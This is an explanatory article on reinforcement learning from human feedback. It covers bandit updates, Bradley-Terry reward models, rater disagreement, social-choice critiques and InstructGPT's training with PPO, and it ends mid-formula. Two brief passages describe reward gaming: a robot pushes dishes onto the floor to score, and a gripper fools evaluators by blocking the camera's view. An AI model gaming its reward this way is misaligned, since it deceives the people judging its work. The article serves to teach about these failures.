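# Reinforcement learning from human feedback for language models, and how it differs from learning by trial and error

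## What reinforcement learning is, and two questions to ask of it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to give answers that people prefer. People read pairs of answers and choose the better one in each. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI used the method to turn its text predictor GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions, and used it again for ChatGPT in 2022.

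Language models need such a method because of how they are first trained. Developers start by training a network on a vast amount of text, mostly from the web, to predict each piece of text from the pieces before it. This produces a *base model*. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) observed that predicting the next word of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. A model can become very good at prediction and still not follow instructions in this way.

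The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the gap with an example. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's large base model Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied the name George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona, fragments about legislation and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through RLHF and other later training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. The base model supplied the right name but did not treat the text as a question to answer. Fortune (2022) described the same problem in GPT-3. If prompted to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might well write more prompts of that kind, as though continuing a list of exercises.

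### A slot machine with three levers

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. A system acts, receives a number called the *reward* that measures how good the action was, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. The field is much older than language models, and most of it has nothing to do with text.

A player faces a slot machine with three levers, A, B and C. Each pull pays one coin or nothing. A pays on 20% of pulls, B on 50% and C on 80%. Pulling a lever is an *action*, and the coin is the *reward*. The player's *policy* is the rule for choosing the next action. Here it consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, one for each lever. The player doesn't know how often each lever pays, so each probability starts at one third.

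Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh give a simple rule for improving such a policy. Each lever has a preference score H, which starts at zero, and the scores fix the probabilities:

p(A) = exp(H(A)) / [exp(H(A)) + exp(H(B)) + exp(H(C))]

and likewise for B and C. After each pull the player compares the reward with a baseline, usually the average reward so far, and adjusts all three scores:

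- to the score of the lever just pulled, add α × (reward − baseline) × (1 − p);
- from the score of each other lever, subtract α × (reward − baseline) × p.

Here p is the current probability of pulling the lever in question, and α, the step size, scales the update from each pull. To keep the arithmetic short, α is 1 and the baseline stays at 0.5.

Suppose the first pull is C and it pays. The reward beats the baseline by 0.5, so C's score rises by 0.5 × 2/3, or 0.33, and the other two scores fall by 0.5 × 1/3, or 0.17. Their exponentials are 1.40 for C and 0.85 for each of the others, which puts C's probability at 1.40 / 3.09, about 45%. Two more pulls give this:

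| Pull | Result | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | C pays 1 | 27.4% | 27.4% | 45.2% |
| 2 | A pays 0 | 17.8% | 29.3% | 52.9% |
| 3 | B pays 1 | 16.5% | 42.3% | 41.1% |

Each win made its lever more likely to be chosen and the loss made its lever less likely, although the rule uses no information about how the machine works inside. The process is also noisy. In the last row, one lucky coin has put B slightly ahead of C, even though C pays far more often. With a smaller α and many more pulls, luck averages out and the probabilities tend to drift towards C.

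They can do so only if the player keeps trying levers that do not currently look best. Taking actions whose results are not yet known is called *exploration*. A player who always pulls the lever with the best average so far, and whose first pull happens to be a win on B, will never try C, because B's average stays above zero while the untried levers remain at zero. Over a hundred pulls, that player wins about fifty coins instead of eighty. Exploring also loses some coins, since some of the pulls go to lever A.

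So far the machine has presented the same situation every time, but in most problems the situation changes. The current situation is called the *state*. For example, the machine could have a lamp that shines red or green, with payouts that are now certain. When the lamp is red, C pays one coin and the lamp stays red, while A pays nothing but turns the lamp green. When the lamp is green, C pays three coins. A policy now has to give separate probabilities for each lamp colour, and a good policy has to look ahead, because an action affects both the reward and the next state.

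The player should therefore maximise the *return*, the sum of the rewards over a run of actions. This sum usually includes *discounting*, which multiplies each reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1 once for every step of delay.

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Starting from red with two pulls left, C followed by C gives 1 + γ, and A followed by C gives 3γ. At γ = 0.9, A followed by C is better, 2.7 against 1.9, but at γ = 0.3 waiting for the larger reward is worse, 0.9 against 1.3. The discount is therefore part of how the goal is defined, and changing it can change which policy is best.

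### How this differs from learning by example

Most machine learning systems learn from correct answers. In *supervised learning*, each training example pairs a situation with the right response, such as a photograph with the word "cat", and training pushes the system's output towards that response. Imitation is supervised learning in which the right response is whatever an expert did.

A reward carries less information than a label. A player who pulls lever B and gets a coin learns that B paid this time, but not what A or C would have paid. A supervised learner would have received the label "C", but someone has to know that label. A learner that copies an expert who always pulls B will also pull B, and has no signal to show it that C is better. Reward makes that discovery possible, but the learner has to pull bad levers to find out that they are bad.

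Language models are trained on both kinds of data, often one after the other. The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. The imitation data contain the question and one good answer, which is to acknowledge the delay politely, explain it and promise a new date. The RLHF data add an answer that people liked less, which tells the student to say they were busy and that professors have to deal with it. Training on the first kind of data is called *supervised fine-tuning*, and it moves the model, token by token, towards one particular text. Lambert contrasts this with RLHF, which works on whole answers. RLHF shows the model what a better answer looks like and also which sorts of answer to avoid, which good examples alone don't show.

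Training a base model falls on the imitation side of this distinction. The "expert" it imitates is the text of the web, good and bad alike, and no part of the procedure scores one continuation as more useful than another.

### A language model as a policy

When reinforcement learning is applied to a language model, the prompt is the state and the answer is the action. The model is the policy because it assigns a probability to every answer it could give to a prompt.

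It does so in small steps. The model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives a probability to every token that might come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these. For a prompt x and an answer y made of the tokens y₁ to yₘ, Zeng and colleagues write

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

where π stands for the policy and the bar means "given". Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of the United States, and the model gives "Washington" a probability of 0.6 as the first token, then 0.9 to a comma, 0.95 to "DC" and 0.8 to the token that ends the answer. The answer "Washington, DC" as a whole has probability 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8, or about 41%. To make that answer more likely, training has to raise one or more of the four factors. In an answer of 200 tokens the product becomes tiny even if the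 model is fairly sure of each step: at 0.9 apiece it is less than one in a billion. Training on long answers therefore shifts probability among great families of similar texts, and hardly ever settles on a single one as the slot-machine player settles on a lever.

The other large difference is the number of levers. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁵¹ possible sequences of just ten tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. A policy that began with equal probabilities, as the slot-machine player did, would in practice never produce a sentence worth rewarding. RLHF instead starts from a model that has already learned to write, which Lambert lists among the main differences from ordinary reinforcement learning, where the policy usually starts out random. The model explores by drawing answers from its own probabilities, which are already concentrated on readable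 text. But if the starting model gives practically no probability to an excellent answer, that answer does not come up in training and so cannot earn a reward.

In one respect the language problem is simpler. Ouyang and colleagues describe their training set-up as a "bandit environment", after the slot machine's nickname, the one-armed bandit. The environment presents a random customer's prompt, the model writes a response, the reward model returns a number, and the episode ends. The prompt corresponds to the lamp, but the response doesn't affect which prompt comes next, so there are no future rewards to plan for or discount. One can also treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state. Because the reward arrives only once, for the complete response, implementations usually set γ to 1 so that early and late tokens count equally. Conversations of several turns and tasks with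 many steps again require planning for future rewards.

### Where the reward comes from, and what a mistake costs

The slot machine's reward was a coin, and the player only had to count. Many of the best-known successes of reinforcement learning had a reward nearly as clear. DQN learned Atari video games from the score on the screen, and AlphaGo improved at the board game Go from its wins and losses. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace the methods back to control engineering, where the designer can usually write the goal as a formula, such as using the least energy in a physical process. They argue that most such formulas determine an explicit best behaviour, while a model of human preferences does not. No formula measures how good a reply to a professor is. The first question to ask of any system that learns this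 way is therefore where its reward comes from.

The second question is what each error does to the world before the policy has improved, since trial and error improves a policy partly through its errors. Lambert introduces reinforcement learning with a thermostat that has to discover when to switch a heater on. The state is the temperature of the room, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches the heater at random and the temperature swings wildly; it arrives at a sensible policy only after many rounds. The swings do no harm in a simulated room, but in a real house in January they might burst the pipes. In what follows, a *costly error* is a mistake during learning that harms someone, destroys something of value or cannot be undone.

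The two questions are independent of each other, so together they make four cases:

| | A mistake during learning costs little | A mistake during learning costs a great deal |
|---|---|---|
| **The reward is a written rule or a measured score** | A program learns an Atari game from its score | A controller learns by experiment on a running fusion reactor, with a formula for the stability of the plasma as its reward |
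| **The reward comes from people's judgements** | A language model learns to answer questions, and a reward model scores its practice answers | A language model learns to manage someone's real email and files, and that person's approval is the reward |

The columns refer to mistakes the system makes while learning. A chatbot's bad advice can do serious harm once the public is using it, but most of the answers a model writes during RLHF go only to the reward model, and a bad one wastes a little computing time. A task can also change columns while its reward formula stays the same. The reactor controller in the table, which is an imagined case, would move to the left-hand column if it learned in a simulator.

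## Human preferences as a substitute for a written reward

A news summary, unlike a game, has no built-in score that a program can read. A developer could reward summaries for being short and for reusing the article's most frequent words, but then a bare list of those words would score well, and each rule added to prevent one such trick leaves room for another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem with a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple function that roughly captures the task often leads to behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted. For example, a robot rewarded whenever its camera shows no dishes on the table can push the dishes onto the floor.

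A person who could never write a reward formula for cleaning a table can still tell a clean table from a dirty one. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, Lambert writes that a core reason RLHF works is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. People cannot demonstrate some tasks at all, such as steering a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one. Judging also has limits, since someone who has not read an article cannot tell whether a summary of it is accurate.

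### Demonstrations, direct reward, ratings and comparisons

A person who can do the task can demonstrate it. The learner can then imitate the demonstration, as in supervised fine-tuning, or infer a reward that would explain the behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, define the second problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a good driver, who balances speed against safety and comfort without being able to say how much each one counts. Their algorithm therefore treats the reward as a weighted sum of known features and learns from the expert's driving. This approach is limited because many rewards explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything, for example, explains any behaviour, because all actions are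 then equally good. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that even perfect information about the best behaviour is not enough to determine which reward produced it.

A person can also watch the learner and approve or disapprove as it acts. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes a framework for this called TAMER. The trainer presses a button for good or bad, and the program learns to predict how much approval each action would get in each state, then takes the action with the highest prediction. Unlike the slot-machine player with the red and green lamp, it does not add up future rewards, because the trainer has already considered the consequences when judging the action. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) reported that the program cleared more than 50 lines of Tetris on average by its third game,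 an order of magnitude faster than the best programs learning alone. Knox and Stone wanted to avoid harmful mistakes during learning, such as a driving program hitting barriers. But the trainer has to keep watching, which nobody could do for the thousands of hours of play that harder games require. Knox and Stone also suspect that trainers raise their standards as the program improves, so the same action gets less approval later.

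Ratings don't require live supervision. A person reads an answer and gives it a score, such as 4 out of 5. In principle, a score carries more information than a choice between two answers, but people use the scale differently. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) lists several sources of noise, including inconsistent use of scales, a tendency to give middle scores, and order effects. A comparison removes the scale, so a strict rater who would score two answers 3 and 1 and a generous rater who would score them 5 and 3 both choose the first answer.

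A comparison doesn't record how strongly the rater prefers one answer. Some developers ask for this, for instance on an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but according to Lambert they commonly reduce the reply to a plain choice before training. The survey's own analysis of one large dataset suggests that plain choices contain most of the information needed to recover the raters' combined preference, and that scores and written comments add only a modest amount. However, that test favours comparisons because it measures how well a preference can be recovered. A comparison also doesn't show whether either answer is good, since the rater may be choosing the less wrong of two wrong answers.

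### From choices to a number

Reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer, but raters only choose between answers. The usual way to convert their choices into numbers is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

Suppose every answer has a true reward r, and a person comparing two answers perceives each reward with a random error ε. The person chooses A over B when

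r(A) + ε(A) > r(B) + ε(B), that is, when ε(B) − ε(A) < r(A) − r(B).

How often this happens depends on how the errors are distributed. Zeng and colleagues derive the model by assuming that the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The difference between two such errors then follows the logistic distribution, and the chance that it falls below a given value d is 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). Putting r(A) − r(B) in place of d gives

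P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)])) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

The right-hand form is the same rule that turned the slot machine's preference scores into probabilities, but with two levers instead of three. Chess's Elo rating system uses a similar rule to predict who will win from the gap in the players' ratings.

Because raters also make mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed that one judgement in ten is random. Half of these random judgements favour A, so when A's reward is higher by 1, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 0.9 × 73.1% + 5%, or about 71%.

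| Difference in reward, r(A) − r(B) | Chance that A wins | With one judgement in ten random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 71% |
| 2 | 88% | 84% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94% |

The reward model takes in an answer (or a clip of a robot) and puts out r. Training fits its predicted chances to people's choices by minimising the *cross-entropy loss*:

loss = −Σ [μ(A) log P(A beats B) + μ(B) log P(B beats A)]

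The sum runs over all comparisons. If the person chose A, μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0; for a tie, both are one half. Suppose the network gives A a reward 1 higher than B's. If the person chose A, the loss is −log 0.731, or 0.31. If the person chose B, it is −log 0.269, or 1.31, and training moves the two rewards closer together. The size of the gradient with respect to the difference in rewards is the gap between the predicted probability of A and μ(A), so a surprising choice changes the network more than an expected one. When the network gives A a reward 5 higher than B's, a single careless vote for B adds 5.0 to the loss, or 2.9 with the allowance for random judgements.

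The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction. A reward of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself, so Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to average zero before using them. The formula also rules out circular preferences. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, all three differences in reward would have to be positive, which is impossible because they add up to zero. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that human preferences are circular when different qualities decide different comparisons, for example when brevity decides one pair and accuracy the next.

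### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, tested whether a reward learned this way could replace a written one in tasks that take long trial and error. Three processes ran side by side:

1. The policy acted in a simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to raise the predicted reward.
2. A person watched pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better clip, declared a tie or declined to compare.
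3. Supervised learning fitted the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far, taking the reward of a clip as the sum of the predicted rewards of its steps.

People compared clips of the policy's behaviour, and their comparisons updated the reward model. The policy then changed its behaviour in response, which produced new clips to compare. Human feedback was affordable because people judged less than 1% of the policy's behaviour, while the reward model scored all of it. For an Atari game, about 5,000 comparisons took around five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

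The reward model was an ensemble, usually of three networks, each trained on a different random sample of the comparisons. The system averaged their rescaled outputs. It asked people to compare the pairs on which the networks disagreed most, but in some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

The researchers took tasks that already had a written reward, hid it from the policy and used it only for grading. The first eight were simulated robot tasks, such as running or balancing a pole. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward, though its results varied more. Human judges were 50% to 100% as efficient as a simulated judge that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. They did better than the simulated judge in a task with a walking robot called Ant, apparently because they were told to prefer clips in which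 the robot stood upright. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, training on the learned reward worked slightly better than training on the true one, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before success.

Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each. The policy learned substantially in most of them. On BeamRider and Pong, training with 3,300 simulated comparisons came close to training on the game score, but on Breakout and Space Invaders the method never caught up. With human judges, the policy failed to get past the first level of Qbert, whose short clips are confusing to watch. In the racing game Enduro, training on human judgments beat training the same kind of algorithm on the score. A random driver hardly ever overtakes anyone, so the score gives it almost nothing to learn from, whereas people rewarded any progress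 towards overtaking. The human results come from a single run for each task, and one of the researchers did the judging in two of the eight robot tasks, so small differences between the curves mean little.

The method was mainly intended for tasks with no written reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from about 900 comparisons between video clips, which took less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) compares this result with that of a reward the researchers wrote by hand in two hours. Their formula multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grew with height and two other quantities, with weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. It also produced a backflip, but a clumsier one. The evidence for this difference is a pair of videos, and the researchers themselves judged the clips used in training.

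The policy still learned by trial and error. Alongside the hour of human judging, it went through about 70 hours of simulated experience, and it must have spent much of that time falling over. The comparisons changed where the reward came from but not the consequences of a mistake.

In one variation, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training, and the policy did badly and sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong it learned to avoid losing points but never learned to score them, so the same volley went on forever. The reward model had captured only the part of the goal that was visible in clips of early behaviour. A learned reward is reliable mainly for the sort of behaviour that people have already judged, and a policy's behaviour keeps moving away from that during training.

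### From what people choose to what they want

The loss function receives only the person's choice, which may not reflect what the person wants. The contractors in these experiments spent three to five seconds on an average pair. In another of OpenAI's tests, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, because evaluators rewarded it for appearing to grasp the object. The researchers solved this by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to judge.

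*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether raters have a preference to report. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions even when they have no opinion, and that a question's wording can create one on the spot. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same effects in two collections of ratings on 100-point scales. In PRISM, where people score chatbot replies, there were 683 cases in which the same person rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in a fifth of these the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request worded differently.

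Ghafouri and colleagues found that such errors lean in one direction, so adding more raters would not cancel them out. The more consistent half of the raters judged requests to be more harmful by 13 points on average, and leaving out the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The results therefore depend heavily on the choice of raters, but the stricter verdicts are not necessarily right, since a person who marks everything as harmful is perfectly consistent. The ratings also come from the noisier format. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a choice between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer probably reflects a stable preference. They are most doubtful about questions of value, such as whether a reply is politically neutral, where developers most need guidance.

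People with clear preferences may still disagree with one another. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot responses on gender-related topics. Raters of the same response differed in 85% of cases, though a single point of difference on a five-point scale was enough to count. The differences between groups are more telling. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than models trained on men's. The effect is small, but it means that whoever hires the raters helps decide how the model behaves.

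A prompt can have more than one right answer. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence, which a person may date to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. In the study, 20 Malaysians marked answers to 107 locally relevant prompts as acceptable or not. Each prompt had three answers, judged by three people. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers had majority support, so a procedure that keeps only one would discard an answer most of the judges accepted. However, participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if each judgment had been independent with that chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would have shown the same pattern. The result is good evidence that people tolerate more than one answer, but weaker evidence that culture divides them.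 The participants' written reasons support the cultural reading better than the count does, since some gave coherent local grounds for a discarded answer.

### A sixty-forty split

Suppose 100 people compare a blunt answer, A, with a gentle one, B, and 60 of them choose A. The average loss is

−0.6 log P(A beats B) − 0.4 log P(B beats A),

which is smallest when the predicted chance for A is exactly 0.6. The difference in reward that gives this chance is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The reward model therefore scores A 0.41 higher than B, whoever is asking.

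Two kinds of population could choose answer A 60 percent of the time. In one, all 100 people are nearly indifferent and would each pick A six times out of ten. In the other, 60 people firmly want the blunt answer, A, and 40 firmly want the gentle one. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that choices between two answers cannot reveal which types of rater made them. Identifying the types requires people to rank three or more answers.

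The reward model still predicts that 40% will choose B, but a policy that maximises the reward gives A every time, because A scores higher. It would do the same if the split were 51 to 49. In practice, a penalty for drifting away from the starting model weakens this effect. Zeng and colleagues give a formula in which the final odds of A are the starting odds times exp(0.41/w), where w is the weight of the penalty. If the model starts out giving both answers equally often, a weight of 1 leaves it at 60 to 40, while a weight of 0.1 makes it give A 98% of the time. This does little harm if all 100 people were nearly indifferent, but if the population is divided, 40 people almost always get the answer they rejected.

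The minority may also have more at stake. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine an assistant that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training counts each user's choice equally, regardless of the stakes, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less often. Most users gain slightly, but the poorer ones lose advice that they may need to attend college.

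Mixing opposed preferences can also lead a reward model to pick up irrelevant cues, such as the format of the text. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of reward models, reports that contradictory pairs had this effect in early experiments. When the content of the answers no longer predicts the choice, the network relies on other features that do.

### Reward learning as an election

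Combining many people's preferences into one ranking is an old problem in the study of voting, and recent critics of RLHF use results from that field. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if raters compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry rewards rank the answers by *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons each answer wins against the others.

The fitted model can score one answer above another that most people prefer. Suppose 60 of 100 people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons against both B and C. B wins 40% against A but 100% against C, an average of 70%. Fitting the model therefore puts B about 0.3 above A, although A would be ahead without C in the data. C may be just a slightly worse copy of B, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists such "clone effects" among the faults that RLHF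 inherits from the Borda rule. The 60 could also make A win by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average to 40%. This is an example of the incentive to misreport that Siththaranjan and colleagues describe.

The severity of this problem depends partly on how developers collect comparisons. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects pairwise majorities when a single person judges each pair. Breaking with the majority is also a fault only if the majority ought to decide, and one can argue that B should win here because nobody ranks it last, while 40 people rank A last.

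In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) judge alignment methods by how satisfied users are on average. They argue that RLHF instead fits the tastes of a "mythical" single user who best explains everyone's choices. They define *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the best average satisfaction any policy could reach to the average satisfaction of the trained policy. It depends on β, which measures how reliably people choose what they like better. At β = 5, a person who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99% of the time. Even then, if each person makes only one comparison, every method has a worst case in which the best policy would satisfy people about 2.5 times as well, because the choices don't contain enough information to do better. For large β, RLHF's distortion is at least about twice the lower limit for all methods, and it can grow exponentially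 with β when training must also keep the policy close to its starting model.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit. It drops the single reward and looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote. From the three answers above, it would choose A. It doesn't help the 40 people in the sixty-forty split, because A wins that vote too. These are worst cases, and both methods may do much better on ordinary data.

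A reward model can even go against a unanimous vote. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) treat principles such as "be helpful" and "avoid toxic language" as the voters and show that a less helpful, more toxic answer can receive the higher reward. A network of limited flexibility cannot fit every comparison, so it fits those that are frequent or involve large differences at the expense of rare and subtle ones. Larger reward models of the types they studied did not remove the problem. For simple linear rewards, training on comparisons spread evenly over all directions of difference, with differences of equal size, restored agreement with unanimous votes. Majorities could still lose, and real data are very different from this, but developers can choose which pairs to show.

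Other remedies preserve the disagreement between raters instead of averaging it. Siththaranjan and colleagues train the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer, so that a wide range signals disagreement. On data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, marking down answers with a wide range made the reward model much less likely to favour harmful replies to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Ali and colleagues more simply trained on every individual rating, which reduced toxicity by roughly 53% more than training on the majority verdict. Part of that gain may come from the extra training data, since there were about three times as many ratings as responses.

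None of these changes can satisfy both the blunt 60 and the gentle 40, because each still produces one policy that treats every user alike. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) allow the policy to treat users differently. In their simplest example, half the users value only one answer and half only the other. Any fixed mix of the two answers gives an average satisfaction of one half, while giving each user their preferred answer raises it to 1. Their algorithm learns a policy that can treat groups differently, even when the groups overlap, from one comparison per person. On people's ratings of four coffees, its distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

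To serve each group of users separately, the developer has to name the groups in advance and know who belongs to them. Chatbot companies can partly infer this from account settings and stored conversations. Separate service is attractive for preferences about coffee or the tone of an answer, but it does not help when a user asks for instructions that could hurt a third person. Users may disagree about whether the model should comply, but the person who could be hurt has a stake in the answer whichever user receives it.

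## How a language model is trained on human feedback

A language model can already write before it is trained on human feedback, so the feedback mainly changes which of its possible answers it gives. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in three stages, and their procedure became the standard. They first fine-tuned the model on example answers written by contractors, then trained a reward model on contractors' rankings of answers, and finally trained the language model by reinforcement learning, using the reward model's scores as the reward.

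### Example answers and rankings

For supervised fine-tuning, Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts, each with a contractor's answer. The loss on one example is −log π(y | x), the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the contractor's answer. The answer "Washington, DC", which had a probability of 41% in the earlier example, has a loss of 0.89. Training lowers the loss by making the answer's tokens more likely. The prompt's tokens usually don't count towards the loss, according to *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting which texts a model has learned from.

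Ouyang and colleagues trained the model on the examples sixteen times. After the first pass, it got worse at predicting contractors' answers that it had not seen, which would normally be a reason to stop. But with more passes, people liked its answers better and the reward model's scores rose. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons why predicting a good answer word for word differs from writing one. The loss does not distinguish a serious error, such as an invented fact, from a harmless one, such as a different synonym. It also pushes the model towards the poor examples in the data, not only the good ones.

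The reward model starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model. Its last layer, which produced probabilities for the next token, is replaced by one that produces a single number. To train it, Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so four answers give 6 and nine give 36. Ranking saves reading time, but the comparisons overlap, because each answer appears in K − 1 of them. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. They solved this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt in one step, with the Bradley-Terry loss averaged over them.

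The finished reward model correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by the contractors it had learned from, and 70% of those made by contractors left out of its training. Two contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The reward model's scores were therefore about as good a guide to one contractor's choice as asking another contractor, and far cheaper.

### Proximal policy optimization

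The last stage used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all, only the reward model's scores for the policy's own answers. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, gives the general form of each update:

change in the policy's weights ∝ Ψ × ∇ log π(a | s)

Moving the weights in the direction of the gradient ∇ log π(a | s) makes action a more likely in state s. The number Ψ measures how good the action was, so a positive Ψ makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The slot-machine rule has this form, with the reward minus the baseline as Ψ and the factors (1 − p) and −p as the gradient.

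In language model training, Ψ is usually the *advantage*, written A, which measures how much better an action turned out than expected. *Proximal policy optimization* (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, computes this expectation with another network, the value function, which estimates the final reward from the text written so far. PPO therefore needs four large networks: the policy, a frozen copy of the initial policy, the reward model and the value function.

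Writing answers is slow, so PPO takes several steps on each batch of them. After the first step, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers, and the scores become a less reliable guide the further it moves. According to *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), maximising the advantage without any restraint leads to excessively large updates. PPO restrains it with the ratio

ρ = (token's probability now) / (token's probability when the policy wrote it).

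It then maximises the average of the following expression over all tokens, which *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out in this form:

min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A]

The clip function leaves ρ unchanged if it lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε and otherwise replaces it with the nearer limit. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token with probability 0.10 has an advantage of +1. Raising its probability to 0.12 raises the expression from 1 to 1.2. Raising it further leaves the expression at 1.2, so there is no more to gain from that token in this batch. With an advantage of −1, the expression stops increasing once the probability has fallen to 0.08.

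PPO takes the minimum of the unclipped and clipped products so that it can correct steps in the wrong direction. All tokens share the same weights, so an update meant for one token can raise another's probability from 0.10 to 0.15 even though its advantage of −1 means the probability should fall. The unclipped product is then −1.5 and the clipped one −1.2. If PPO used only the clipped product, the expression would be flat at this point and the error would remain. The minimum is −1.5, which still falls as the probability rises, so the next step lowers the token's probability.

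PPO may restrict updates more than language models need. Zeng and colleagues cite an argument that updates are less noisy in language-model fine-tuning than in the problems for which PPO was designed. A simpler method called RLOO drops the value function and draws several answers to the same prompt. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus a baseline, which is the average reward of the other answers. If three answers earn 1, 2 and 6, their advantages are −3, −1.5 and 4.5. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses the average of the whole group as the baseline and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Lambert reports that early imitators of ChatGPT used PPO because OpenAI was widely known to have used a variant of it, and that later projects showed that simpler methods were promising.

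### The penalty for drifting away

Clipping limits how far the policy moves on each batch, but thousands of small steps can still take it a long way. RLHF therefore adds a penalty for distance from the model at the start of this stage, which researchers call the reference model, π_ref. The full objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

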